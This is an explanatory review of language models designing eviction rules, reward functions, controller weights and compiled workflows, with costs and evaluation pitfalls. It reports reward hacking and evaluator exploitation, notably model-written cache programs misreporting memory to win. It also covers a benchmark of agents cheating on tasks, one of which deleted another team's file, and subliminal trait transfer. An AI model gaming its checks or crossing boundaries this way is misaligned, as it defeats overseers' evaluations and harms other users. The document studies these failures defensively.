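PolicySmith, an earlier system by much the same group, searches for a new eviction rule for each recording. In *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!*, Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, write only the function that gives each item a priority. The cache evicts the item with the lowest priority. The model wrote 500 versions in 20 rounds of 25, using the two best so far as examples in each round. To score each version, the evaluator replayed one recording and counted the misses, or requests for items that weren't in the cache.

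One of the winning rules first gives an item 20 points for each past request. It then subtracts a point for every 300 units of time since the last request and a point for every 500 bytes of size. If the cache recently evicted the item and then had to fetch it again, the item gets a bonus. Otherwise it loses 40 points. For example, a 4,000-byte item with three requests, the last 3,000 time units ago, and no recent eviction gets 60 − 10 − 8 − 40 = 2 points. The rule then adjusts this score by comparing the item with the rest of the cache.

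Dwivedula and colleagues produced eight such rules, four from each of two collections of recordings. Each rule matched or beat all 14 established rules on the recording used to develop it. They also tried each rule on the other recordings in its collection. The best two beat all 14 established rules on 48% of the recordings in one collection and 64% in the other, while the worst two did so on 14% and 21%. On average across each collection, the established rule GDSF did better than any of the new ones. PolicySmith also generated rules for the Linux kernel that control how fast a computer sends data over a network.

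The group's later system, Vulcan, covers more tasks. Its search used a mix of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

| Task | Main comparison | Result | Model cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running jobs on cheap machines that the provider can take back, one region | Uniform Progress, the best published rule | 4.9 times the saving | $11 |
| The same task with a choice of regions | A version of Uniform Progress that takes the regions in turn | Cheaper in 4 of 6 scenarios | $5 |
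| Cache eviction in 32 settings | Nine established rules | Best in 2 settings, in the top three in 13 | $272 |
| Moving data between fast and slow memory | ARMS, a recent hand-designed system | 14.2% better on the program used in the search, equal on the others | $36 for three rules |

The first task gave the clearest gain. Cloud companies rent out spare machines for as little as an eleventh of the normal price, but can take them back at any moment. The scheduler for a job with a deadline therefore has to keep choosing between a cheap machine, a normal one and waiting. Uniform Progress is built on the assumption that cheap machines are unreliable, and it switches to a normal one whenever the job falls behind an even pace. In 52% of the 21,600 simulated jobs, this cost more than a simple rule that waits for cheap machines as long as the deadline allows. Vulcan's rule depends on how often cheap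 machines have been available. If they were available less than 35% of the time, or less than 50% of the time with only short unbroken stretches, it switches to a normal machine sooner. Otherwise it waits longer. Vulcan's rule saved an average of $7.12 per job compared with the simple rule.

The cache results are more mixed. In one setting, based on traffic from Twitter, Vulcan's rule missed 35.4% of requests, while two well-regarded rules, SIEVE and S3-FIFO, missed 73.4% and 72.5%. But Vulcan beat all nine established rules in only two of the 32 settings. Its cache rules also took on average 13.4 times as long as FIFO to process the same requests. Dwivedula and colleagues found that having one of these rules compare only five randomly chosen items at a time cut its processing time from 15 times FIFO's to 5 times, with little effect on misses.

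The memory rule was tuned on ordinary computers set up to imitate a newer type of memory, and it still worked on the real hardware. That is encouraging because running every candidate on the real hardware would have been much more expensive. However, one of the two other memory rules did slightly worse than ARMS on the program used to develop that rule, so tuning a rule to a workload doesn't guarantee a gain even on that workload.

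### Keeping the model inside trusted code

Vulcan is also meant to limit the damage a bad candidate can do. Dwivedula and colleagues first let Claude Opus 4.5 edit the code of a cache simulator freely, in ten separate attempts by a coding agent. Four of the ten programs changed counters they were only supposed to read. One program released the same piece of memory twice, which can crash a program or corrupt its data. None of the tests triggered this error, so an engineer who relied on them would have installed the program.

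They then tried the opposite extreme, in which the cache used FIFO or LRU to pick eight items and the model could write only the rule that chose which of them to evict. This removed the dangerous errors, but also nearly all of the benefit. The best rule built on LRU reduced misses by up to 7.76% compared with FIFO, while ordinary LRU reduced them by up to 7.53%.

Vulcan takes a middle course by letting the model write one of two kinds of function:

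- VALUE takes measurements of the system and returns a number, such as how many servers to run.
- RANK gives each candidate a score, and the surrounding code sorts the candidates and acts on the result. A cache evicts the item at the bottom.

Human developers write everything around this function. They decide when it runs, what it can measure and how the system carries out its decision. The function can't store anything between calls, but the model can attach ready-made "listeners" that keep running averages, percentiles and similar statistics of a measurement. In the task with cheap machines, removing the listeners cut the saving by more than half, because the function no longer had a record of whether cheap machines had recently been scarce.

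For the water tank, a developer would write the code that reads the sensor and moves the valve. The model would write only a VALUE function that returns 1 for open and 0 for closed, perhaps using a listener that tracks the average level over the past minute. A mistake in this function could still flood the room, but it couldn't damage the code that reads the sensor.

The model has to write the function in Anvil, a small language designed for this purpose. Anvil has no way to handle memory directly, no functions that call themselves and no loops without a fixed limit. A compiler rejects any program that breaks these rules, then translates the rest into ordinary C code. As a result, every program that gets through has three properties:

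- It never reads or writes memory that it shouldn't.
- It never uses more and more memory over time.
- It always finishes.

Nobody has to prove this separately for each candidate, since it follows from the limits of the language. It does depend on the listeners and other trusted code having the same properties, but developers only need to check those once. The guarantee also doesn't cover whether the rule makes good decisions. An eviction rule that always threw out the most popular item would pass, and the evaluator would have to catch it. (Proving that a program does what its specification requires is a separate and harder problem.)

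These limits had surprisingly small drawbacks. With one region to choose from, Vulcan's rule saved $2.81 more per job than the best rule from an unrestricted search with the same number of rounds, perhaps because Vulcan had fewer possibilities to explore. With several regions, Vulcan's rule saved about 7% less than the unrestricted search's best rule. Developers had to write between 62 and 104 lines of surrounding code for each task, and the same 74 lines worked for all 32 cache settings.

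Liu and colleagues similarly restrict the model they use to search for rules that discard unimportant parts of an image before a vision-language model processes it. The searching model can only modify an existing rule by combining ready-made operations from a set of 131. If the result fails an automatic check, the software uses the existing rule instead.

### Why the winner's score is too high

Even when the evaluator is unbiased, the best score in a large search usually overstates how good the program is. Suppose someone tests 1,000 equally good water-tank programs, each on a different simulated day. Some days are easier than others, so the scores vary by chance. If this noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, about two-thirds of the programs will score within 2 points of their true quality. But the search picks the program with the highest score, which in this case scored highest only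 because it was tested on an easy day.

If the noise is normally distributed, the winner's score will exceed its true quality by σ × m(N) on average, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and m(N) is the average largest value among N draws from a standard normal distribution. For 1,000 programs, m(N) is about 3.24, so if σ is about 2 points, the winner's score will be about 6.5 points too high on average.

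| Equally good programs tested | Average overestimate with noise of 2 points |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points |
| 1,000 | 6.5 points |
| 10,000 | 7.7 points |

In a real search, some programs are better than others, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the programs' true quality also has a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest-scoring of 1,000 programs will score about 9.2 points above the mean, and on average half of that lead will be luck.

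The solution is to test the winner again on cases that played no part in the search. If every program faces the same ten simulated days, a program may get exactly the same score on every run, so the score seems free of noise even though the winner may only be good at those ten days. The new cases also have to be used sparingly, because if a disappointing result leads to more searching and another test on the same cases, they gradually become part of the search.

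Each of PolicySmith's rules did at least as well as all 14 established rules on the recording used to select it from 500 candidates, but that is where luck and over-specialisation would help most. The results on other recordings are fairer, though also a harder test, since PolicySmith's rules are meant for one workload. A better test of such rules would use later traffic from the same system.

Vulcan separates the search from the final test better. In the task with cheap machines, the search scored candidates on 5% of the simulated jobs, and the reported savings were measured on all of them, so 95% of the jobs in the final test were new. For caches, the search used the first million requests of each recording, and the final test used the whole recording. This may partly explain why Vulcan's cache rules beat every established rule much less often than PolicySmith's did on their own recordings.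 Another likely reason is that Vulcan's rules faced stronger competition, including two machine-learning rules that weren't in the earlier comparison.

### Programs that exploit the evaluator

A fresh test set doesn't help if the evaluator has a flaw, because the winner can exploit the same flaw again. For example, besides the coding agent, Dwivedula and colleagues ran a 50-round evolutionary search in which Claude Opus 4.5 could write a complete cache program. The simulator relied on each program to report the extra memory it used to track each item. Several programs, including the one with the best score, reported 16 bytes but used up to 40.

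The simulator therefore let these programs store more than would really fit. Suppose each item takes 100 bytes and the cache has 116,000 bytes. It can hold 1,000 items with 16 bytes of extra data per item, but only 828 with 40 bytes. A program that uses 40 bytes but reports 16 still keeps 1,000 items, so it has fewer misses than one with the same eviction rule that reports all 40. It would have the same advantage on any new recording. After Dwivedula and colleagues corrected the programs by hand, the best one performed about as well as several established rules, with 1.2% to 13.66% fewer misses than FIFO.

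They describe these errors as bugs, and the model need not have intended to cheat. A search keeps whatever scores well, including mistakes that happen to raise the score. Vulcan prevents this particular mistake because its rules only return a score for each item and never manage memory. The simulator could also have measured the memory instead of relying on the program's report.

A reward can also have loopholes even when its code has no errors. In Bosio and Mueller's pendulum task, many programs just kept the pendulum spinning. A steady spin repeatedly takes it past the top, which earns roughly 0.6 points per step under their formula, much less than balancing but far more than hanging still. They found the formula by trial and error, and it gave the best results of those they tried.

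Models can also cheat more directly while they work. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The test covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. The cheating rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives further results and details.

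| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The exact ranking of the top models is uncertain. For Claude Opus 5.5, for example, the confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be due to chance.

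Gray Swan counts tampering with the scoring system, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect as cheating. In one example that Faisal describes, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using. Because the rates include all these kinds of cheating, they don't measure how often a model's programs will exploit a flawed evaluator. That also depends on how easy the flaw is to find.

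Even a very low rate could matter in a large search, though. If 0.8% of 1,000 candidates exploited a flaw, that would be eight programs, and if the flaw gave them a big enough advantage, one of them would win. So before anyone installs the winner, someone should read it and find out why it scored so well, especially if its lead is surprisingly large.

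## Training or editing a small neural controller

The searches described so far all produced a program. A language model can also help make a neural network that then runs the machine without the language model. In the older method, the language model writes the reward function, and reinforcement learning sets the network's weights. In a newer method, the language model writes the weights itself.

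### Writing the reward

Suppose a model's first reward for the water tank gives one point for every second the level is above 40 cm. A small network trained on the simulated tank by reinforcement learning soon learns to leave the valve open. The tank overflows, but the level never drops below 40 cm, so the network earns the full 3,600 points each hour. A controller that holds the level near 50 cm earns slightly less, because people sometimes draw enough water to bring the level below 40 cm, perhaps for a minute in every hour.

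The reward doesn't show this problem, because overflowing earns the most points. The engineer needs a separate measure of success, such as the share of time the level spends between 40 and 60 cm. The language model receives this result along with the training record, which shows an average level of 100 cm. It then changes the reward to subtract 5 points for every second above 60 cm, and training starts again.

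| Controller | Points per hour, first reward | Points per hour, with the penalty | Time between 40 and 60 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valve always open (tank full) | 3,600 | −14,400 | 0% |
| Level held near 50 cm | 3,540 | 3,540 | 98% |
| Valve always shut (tank empty) | 0 | 0 | 0% |

A penalty can also be too large. To protect the valve from wear, the model might subtract 4,000 points for each movement. If the tank needs refilling every hour, opening and closing the valve for a refill subtracts 8,000 points, and the refill adds back at most 3,600. The highest-scoring strategy is then to leave the valve shut and let the tank run dry.

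### Eureka and DrEureka

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) automated this loop with GPT-4. The paper cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error, and 89% said the resulting rewards were less than ideal.

GPT-4 received a short description of the task and the parts of the simulator's code that define the robot's state and actions. It wrote 16 reward functions, and PPO trained a controller on each. A separate score measured how well each controller did the task. GPT-4 then received the best reward function, its score and a record of how each part of the reward had changed during training, and wrote 16 more. The record helps because a single score can't show which part of a reward failed. Each run had five rounds and each task had five runs, so GPT-4 wrote 400 reward functions per task.

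One published example is for turning an object in a robot hand:

reward = 0.5 · exp(−30r) + 0.3 · exp(−10d) − 0.2p

Here r measures how far the object is from the target orientation, d is the distance from the object to the nearest fingertip, and p is a penalty for spinning. The previous draft added d to the reward, which gave the hand more points for keeping its fingers away from the object. The revision fixed that mistake, but its new penalty is largest just above a rotation speed of 0.5 and then shrinks, because it is zero up to 0.5 and exp(−5(speed − 0.5)) above that. A speed of 0.6 loses the hand 0.12 points, and a speed of 1.5 loses it almost none. If the aim was to discourage fast spinning, the formula does the opposite, which a careful reader can spot in the reward code.

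Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with 10 kinds of robot. Its rewards matched or beat those written by human experts on 24 of the tasks, with an average improvement of 52% on a normalized scale. The human rewards were a fairly strong baseline, since the experts had designed the tasks themselves and the training settings were tuned to suit their rewards. But all the tests ran in simulation, so they couldn't show whether a controller would wear out a real robot's motors.

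The group moved to physical robots the following year. In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) found that a controller can often score higher in simulation by overworking the motors or moving unnaturally. They therefore told the model to include safety terms in the reward, such as one for smooth movement. They asked for these from the start because a safety term added later can swamp the rest of the reward, as the 4,000-point penalty did in the tank.

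DrEureka also has the language model choose how to vary the simulator. Engineers can't know the exact friction of every floor a robot will cross, so they train controllers in many slightly different simulated worlds, a method called domain randomization. DrEureka first runs a trained controller while changing one property at a time, such as friction or mass, and records the range of values in which the controller still works. The model then decides which properties to vary and by how much within those ranges. A final round of training produces the controllers for the real robot.

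On a Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot, these controllers walked 34% faster and 20% farther across several real surfaces than controllers trained with an existing human design. On a robot hand, the best controller rotated a cube nearly four times as often in a fixed time as the one trained with a human design. In a third task, which had no human design for comparison, the robot balanced on a yoga ball for minutes. Each controller was trained in its own set of simulated worlds, so Ma and colleagues couldn't rank them fairly in simulation and compared them on the real robots. The cube result is for the best of several controllers, so luck probably contributed to it.

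Later systems keep the basic loop. RF-Agent organises the search for rewards as a tree, and Revolve adds human feedback (both cited in *ROOT*, 2026). *RHO* (2026) cites STRIDE, which applies the loop to humanoid walking, and EvoNav, which applies it to robot navigation. It also cites MAESTRO, which trains groups of agents and shapes their training tasks as well as their rewards.

A model can write a whole simulator in the same way. For the tank, it might write one with steady demand, then add a morning rush and a sensor that sometimes sticks. But one misunderstanding can end up in both the simulator and the reward. If the model writes both as if water stopped the moment the valve closes, the controller will score well in training, but the real tank may still overflow.

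### Writing the weights directly

*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, November 2026) showed that a language model can read a network's weights as text and write new ones. Ordinary training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly changes all the weights slightly in whatever direction improves the score. In weight-space programming, the language model works out what the weights should be.

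The tank shows how this is possible. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, describes a way to build an exact threshold from two neurons. If the sensor reports whole centimetres, the 50 cm rule becomes:

close = relu(level − 49) − relu(level − 50)

The function relu(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. At 47 cm the result is 0 − 0 = 0, so the valve opens. At 50 cm it is 1 − 0 = 1 and at 53 cm it is 4 − 3 = 1, so the valve closes in both cases. Unlike in a trained network, a reader can find the number 50 in this one. More neurons can combine several thresholds into rules such as "if the level is low and the pipe is working, open the valve".

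Gross had two models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, write networks for three small decision problems. In all 18 runs, the first network had the highest possible chance of success, which an automatic checker calculated from a complete description of the problem.

*Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) reviews the logs that Takehi and colleagues released from their work using GPT-6 Astra on games, and separates the well-measured results from the anecdotes. In one strong result, a simulated car had to back up before jumping a ramp, and its trained controller failed in all 256 attempts. Astra changed 3.5% of the controller's weights in a single reply, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 test attempts. Astra also wrote a network for Breakout from scratch. It averaged 517.4 points, compared with 25.3 for a network that PPO had trained for 500 million steps.

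Maier points out that Astra first designed a program for Breakout (work out where the ball will land and move the paddle there) and then translated it into network weights. Takehi and colleagues didn't make the obvious comparison with the same rule in ordinary code. If the code played equally well, there would be little reason to turn it into a network. Repairing the car's controller is a better argument for the method because that network already existed.

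### A steering network on a real tractor

In *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller*, Oksanen (2026) tried both repairing a controller and writing one from scratch on a physical machine. The controller is a network with 253 weights that steers a research tractor along a path. Twenty times a second, it receives the positions of the next stretches of path, the wheel angle and its own recent commands, and returns how fast to change the wheel angle.

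The starting network had learned to steer a simulated tractor that responded quickly. The research tractor responds more slowly. After a command, nothing happens for 0.45 seconds, and then the wheels take another 0.75 seconds to make about two-thirds of the turn. The network therefore kept correcting errors that it had already corrected, and the tractor weaved. In simulation, it strayed more than two metres from 352 of 512 test paths.

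GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each received the network's weights and the tractor's equations. Each model could propose new weights up to 25 times and see how those weights performed in simulation, but it couldn't run code. In a separate session, each model started with all the weights set to zero. The table compares the results with pure pursuit, a standard rule that steers towards a point a fixed distance ahead on the path.

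| Controller | Simulated paths failed, of 512 | Average error in simulation | Average error on the real tractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting network | 352 | – | Not driven |
| Repaired by Astra | 0 | 7.8 cm | Between 19.8 and 27.8 cm |
| Repaired by Fable | 1 | 9.0 cm | 19.8 cm |
| Written from zero by Astra | 0 | 4.9 cm | Between 19.8 and 27.8 cm |
| Written from zero by Fable | 0 | 7.0 cm | 27.8 cm |
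| Pure pursuit | 0 | 7.0 cm | 18.5 cm |
| Starting network, retrained with PPO | 0 | 2.8 cm | 12.6 cm |

Retraining gave the most accurate controller but took 20 million simulated steps. A random search with 1,000 trials came fairly close to the models' repairs, but it failed every path when it started from zero.

The simulated feedback was important. In a separate test, ten Fable agents each proposed one repair without any simulation. All ten identified the slow steering as the cause, but only two of the repaired networks completed every path, and three did worse than the original.

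On the real tractor, eight controllers took turns over a 2.8 km course, with an operator in the cab who never had to intervene. The tractor drifted on the sloping field with all of them, because neither the networks nor pure pursuit can build up a correction for a persistent error. Oksanen therefore doesn't treat the field results as a ranking. They show that weights written by a language model can work outside simulation, at least at walking pace, on one field and with one tractor. Each combination of model and starting point had only one session, and Oksanen also used the two repair sessions to develop the prompt.

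### Repairing much larger robot networks

Other researchers have edited π0.5, a robot controller with more than three billion weights that takes camera images and written instructions. Part of π0.5 is a vision-language model, so a robot that uses it still runs a kind of language model after the editing agent is removed.

*Weight-Space Programming for Targeted Repair of Robot Foundation Models* (Coelho and Solowjow, 2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to look for situations where a simulated two-armed robot repeatedly got stuck. For example, its gripper sometimes hovered just above a bell it had to press. Claude searched the part of the network that produces movements for neurons that were almost never active, and found six among 73,728. It rewired two of them, one for each arm, to respond when the robot was stuck and add a small corrective movement. Each repair changed about 6,000 weights.

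| Task | Success before | Success after | Scenes fixed | Scenes broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit a block with a hammer | 56.5% | 70.5% | 41 | 13 |
| Press a bell | 87.3% | 96.7% | 29 | 1 |
| Put objects in a basket | 67.7% | 84.4% | 121 | 37 |
| Put a can in a pot | 38% | 41% (could be chance) | – | – |
| Turn a switch | – | No clear gain in early tests | – | – |

Coelho and Solowjow also reversed the bell repair, so that it lifted the gripper instead of lowering it. Hovering failures rose from 4 to 19 in 100 scenes, which is good evidence that the repair worked for the intended reason. But the successful repairs also caused failures in scenes that the robot had handled before, so anyone installing one would need to repeat the old tests as well as check the original fault.

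In *Can LLMs Debug Robots by Editing Their Weights?* (Zhang, Wang and Lin, 2026), the fault was in understanding instructions. The simulated robot could turn on a stove, but when told to "activate the cooking appliances heat source" it picked up a plate. GPT-6 Astra found the numbers that represent words such as "cooker" and moved them towards the numbers for familiar words such as "stove":

new = (1 − α) · old + α · target

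With α = 1, the unfamiliar word gets the same numbers as the familiar one, and with α = 0.5, its numbers move halfway towards the familiar word's. The best of three sessions changed the numbers for 65 words or parts of words. Success on 765 reworded instructions rose from 86.3% to 92.0%, as the edits fixed 48 failures and caused 4 new ones. Outcomes didn't change for the 430 instructions without an edited word, because the robot never looks up the changed numbers for them. Using α = 1 for every edit did nearly as well, at 90.5%, so swapping the words in the instruction might also work, though Zhang, Wang and Lin didn't test that.

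Astra's edits were much less successful on other faults, such as changed camera angles and recovery from mistakes. In 12 of 13 further sessions, Astra decided that its edit wasn't good enough to keep, and the remaining edit brought no clear gain. In two of those 12 sessions, nobody carried out the final clean-up, so the rejected weights stayed in the files, where a company could have released them by mistake.

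These two studies suggest that editing works best when the robot already has the skill and something simple keeps it from using that skill. Neither study tested a physical robot.

### What a network can inherit from the model

A language model's oversights and design preferences can carry over into the network it trains or edits. If the model omits a penalty for overfilling, the controller overfills the tank. Given the same prompt, Astra repaired the tractor's network by adjusting groups of weights, while Fable set 227 of the 253 weights to zero and wrote its own controller into the rest. Oksanen concludes that the engineer should specify whether to keep the old network, because otherwise the model decides.

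There is also evidence of subliminal learning, in which one language model passes a trait to another through training data that never mentions it. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) explains, Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a "teacher" model to be obsessed with, say, cats, and had it continue lists of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. A "student" model trained on those lists sometimes picked up the obsession, and might answer a question about its favourite animal with "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Cloud and colleagues found this mainly when the teacher and student had started from the same base model.

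*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) replicates the general result in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, although some effects differed in size. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) looks for the effect in a wider range of data, including lists of colours and minerals, computer code and news summaries. The cause is still in dispute. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that learns a small adjustment to a model instead of changing all its weights. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how it fine-tunes those models, so these results can't easily show whether LoRA is the cause.

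None of these experiments involved anything like the tractor's steering network, which has 253 weights, shares no base model with Astra or Fable, and cannot represent a favourite animal. A controller trained on a model-written reward is even further from these experiments, because it learns from scores in a simulator and is never trained on the model's own output. Even two networks of the same kind can differ too much for a change in one to carry over to the other. *WeightCode* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) found that copying a successful weight edit into an independently trained network didn't reproduce the gain.

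So subliminal learning is little reason to worry about small controllers of this kind, though the experiments don't rule out that a controller could inherit hidden traits in some other way. The experiments are more relevant if the artefact is a small language model that a company has trained on the output of a larger one from the same family.

### Inspecting a network and reading a program

To make the tank's program keep the water at 60 cm instead of 50, an engineer changes one number. In the two-neuron network, the engineer changes 49 and 50 to 59 and 60. A network trained by reinforcement learning probably has no such number to change, so the engineer has to retrain it or ask a language model to work out an edit.

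Language models are becoming useful for interpreting small neural networks. Oksanen asked Astra and Fable how each weight of an earlier steering network affected the stability of the steering. Of the 248 weights that had an effect, Astra gave the right direction of effect for all of them and Fable for 227. The test covered only small corrections while driving nearly straight, and the ability declines as networks get larger. Oksanen cites a test by Liu and Yang (2026) in which Astra read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse with 3,457.

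The networks that the models wrote for the tractor are also easier to check than trained ones. Fable's repair has only 25 nonzero weights. One part calculates a wheel angle from the tractor's position and the curve ahead, and another turns the wheels towards that angle. For the controller it wrote from scratch, Fable stated that one of the steering gains was −11.46, and Oksanen measured −11.459. Further training can make these networks harder to check. PPO reduced the error of Astra's from-scratch controller from 4.9 to 3.1 cm in simulation, but it also made most of the zero weights nonzero.

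Testing can miss things that reading a program would reveal. In one of Gross's runs, a repair raised the share of situations in which the network chose the best action to 98.4%, but the network no longer met its safety requirement. The basket repair to π0.5 changed the robot's movements at least 180 times as much near an object as at any other stage of the task. Coelho and Solowjow intended this, but a tester who watched only the other stages would hardly have noticed the edit. If the controller were a program, someone reading the code could see the same correction as an "if" statement.

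## Cost, speed and repeatability without the model

Whether a frozen program is cheaper than a system that calls the model for every decision depends on how often the system acts and how often someone has to redesign it, because the frozen program costs more to design but very little to run.

### The break-even point

Let D be the cost of designing the program, a the cost of one run with the model in the loop, and r the cost of one run of the finished program. The program becomes the cheaper choice after n runs, where

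n = D / (a − r)

Suppose the water tank's rule costs $20 to design and each call to the model would cost $0.002. The chip beside the valve costs almost nothing to run, so r is about zero and n is 20 / 0.002 = 10,000 decisions. At ten decisions a second, the rule would pay for itself in about 17 minutes. At the tank's actual rate of one a second, it would take about 2 hours and 47 minutes.

*Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) measured these costs for requests someone might make of a phone assistant. An agent first handled 46 requests in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps. A coding agent then read the records of those runs and wrote a fixed workflow for each of three kinds of request. Both agents used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheap model.

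| Request | Design cost | Agent, per run | Workflow, per run | Model calls left in the workflow | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow artists of one genre with enough followers | $0.110 | $0.0022 | $0.00002 | 1 | 50 runs |
| Move one alarm and turn off the rest | $0.063 | $0.0016 | $0.00003 | 2 | 41 runs |
| Remove songs by release year | $0.126 | $0.0041 | $0 | 0 | 31 runs |

On 30 new cases, the workflows succeeded every time and the agent succeeded 29 times. The median run took 0.6 seconds for the workflows and 46 seconds for the agent. The song workflow needs no model because ordinary code can find the year in "released before 2021". The other two workflows use a cheap specialised model to choose from a list, for example to match the request to one of the app's genres.

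These design costs cover only the models. If an engineer spent an hour checking the alarm workflow, at a cost of $60, its break-even point would rise from 41 runs to about 39,000. Cheaper models also raise the break-even point, because each avoided call saves less.

*Agentic Compilation* (Chundru, 2026) estimates a much larger saving for collecting five facts from each of 500 web pages. Calling a model at every step would cost about $150, or $15 with heavy caching, while having a model write the procedure once costs less than $0.10. The $15 figure is the fairer comparison, since few people would pay to send a model the same kind of page in full 2,500 times. Chundru works for Selfotix, a company with an interest in the result. The model failed to produce a usable procedure in 6% to 20% of attempts, depending on the task, but this hardly affects the cost, because even an 80% success rate means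 an average of only 1.25 attempts.

### What repairs do to the saving

If the program needs a repair costing P after every L runs, the repairs add P/L to the cost of each run. The break-even point becomes

n = D / (a − r − P/L)

If P/L is at least a − r, the program never becomes cheaper. For the tank, a $20 repair is worthwhile only if the rule then lasts more than 10,000 decisions. A rule that lasts a month covers about 2.6 million decisions, so the repair adds less than a thousandth of a cent to the cost of each.

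The risk is greater for jobs that run less often. Suppose a model reads a bank statement for $0.50, while a program that does the same job costs $20 to write and another $20 to repair each time the bank changes the layout.

| Statements between layout changes | Repair cost per statement | Saving per statement | Program is cheaper after about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | $0.05 | $0.45 | 44 statements |
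| 80 | $0.25 | $0.25 | 80 statements |
| 50 | $0.40 | $0.10 | 200 statements |
| 40 | $0.50 | $0 | Never |
| 20 | $1.00 | −$0.50 | Never |

Some evidence from everyday use suggests that the saving can persist despite repairs. *Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) describes a system that handles tens of thousands of network incidents a month at Microsoft Azure. An agent investigates each new kind of incident. If its solution keeps working, the system gradually replaces the agent's steps with fixed code. The system stops using the model entirely only after at least 50 successful runs of a version that is mostly fixed code, and a human review.

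Over eight months, the share of incidents handled without a model rose from zero to about 45%. The agent cost per incident fell by more than 70% while the number of incidents roughly doubled, so total spending on the agent fell by around 40% or more. This wasn't a controlled comparison, and other changes may have contributed to the savings. In one case, a firmware update changed the format of a command's output, and a fixed workflow could no longer read it. The system started using the model again for that workflow until it had completed enough runs without trouble. Although this kind of repair is automatic, the owner pays for model calls again while it lasts.

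### Compiled AI and the work that still needs a model

The most detailed comparison of a compiled workflow with live model calls comes from Trooskens and colleagues, who have a model write short functions that fit into tested templates. Each program has to pass four stages of validation before release:

1. **Security.** Scanning tools look for dangerous code, such as a place where a user's text could run as a database command.
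2. **Syntax.** Other tools check that the code is valid and that it uses each type of data consistently.
3. **Execution.** The program runs on test inputs in an isolated environment, where it has to finish, handle errors and return its results in the right form.
4. **Accuracy.** The system compares the program's outputs with known correct answers.

If a program fails, the model receives the error and tries again.

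In the function-calling test, the system had to turn a plain-language request into a call to the right function with the right values. Trooskens and colleagues compared their programs with Claude Opus 4.5 answering each request directly, and with the same model running in LangChain and AutoGen, two popular frameworks for building agents. They counted tokens, the small pieces of text that providers charge for.

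| | Compiled program | Direct model | LangChain | AutoGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens to write the program | 9,600 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tokens per request | 0 | 552 | 740 | 805 |
| Tokens for 1,000 requests | 9,600 | 552,000 | 740,000 | 805,000 |
| Estimated cost of a million requests a month | $555 | $22,000 | $29,400 | $31,900 |

Compiling the program takes 9,600 tokens once, while the direct model uses 552 tokens per request, so the two break even at about 17 requests. At 1,000 requests, the compiled program uses 57 times fewer tokens. Its median response time was 4.5 milliseconds, compared with 2,004 for the direct model. The monthly costs are projections that assume $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, and they include $500 for servers in every case.

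The compiled approach completed 384 of the 400 tasks. In the other 16, the program ran without errors but gave a wrong answer, which the accuracy stage caught. That stage needs correct answers to compare with, so a company without a good set of examples could have put those 16 programs into use.

Invoices were much harder. A version with no model at run time used fixed text patterns, such as "take the number after 'Total'", and got 20.3% of the key fields right, compared with 80.0% for the direct model. It found 10.1% of customer names and 9.2% of amounts. The invoices had too many layouts and poor scans for a short list of patterns to cover. A small network trained on invoices might have done better, but Trooskens and colleagues didn't test one.

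The variant that calls the model to extract the fields matched the direct model on key fields and did better on the individual lines of each invoice, getting 80.4% right compared with 74.5%. Its median time per invoice was also shorter, at 2.7 seconds compared with 6.3. But about a tenth of the invoices needed retries, one of which took three minutes, and these raised its average time to 10.3 seconds.

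Trooskens and colleagues also sketch how an insurer could use the same split between fixed code and model calls to decide whether to approve a diabetes drug. The model extracts a few facts from the patient's notes. Fixed code then approves the drug if the patient has type 2 diabetes, or if the patient has a body mass index of at least 30 and an earlier treatment has failed. The code sends the case to a person if the extracted blood-sugar value is implausible. The decision rule is easy to audit, but its result depends on the model reading the notes correctly. The code does not check whether the diagnosis is plausible, so if the model wrongly reports diabetes, the code approves the drug.

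### Restricting what the model writes or sees

*PlanCompiler* (Harikumar, 2026) gives the model less to write. In a single call, the model chooses, connects and configures ready-made blocks from a library of 25, such as "read a spreadsheet", "filter the rows" and "save to a database". The only code it writes is short expressions such as database queries.

Ordinary software then makes seven checks on the plan:

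- Every block exists in the library.
- Every connection joins two blocks in the plan.
- The type of data leaving one block suits the next.
- The plan has no loops.
- No block stands alone.
- Every block after the first has exactly one input.
- Every required setting is present.

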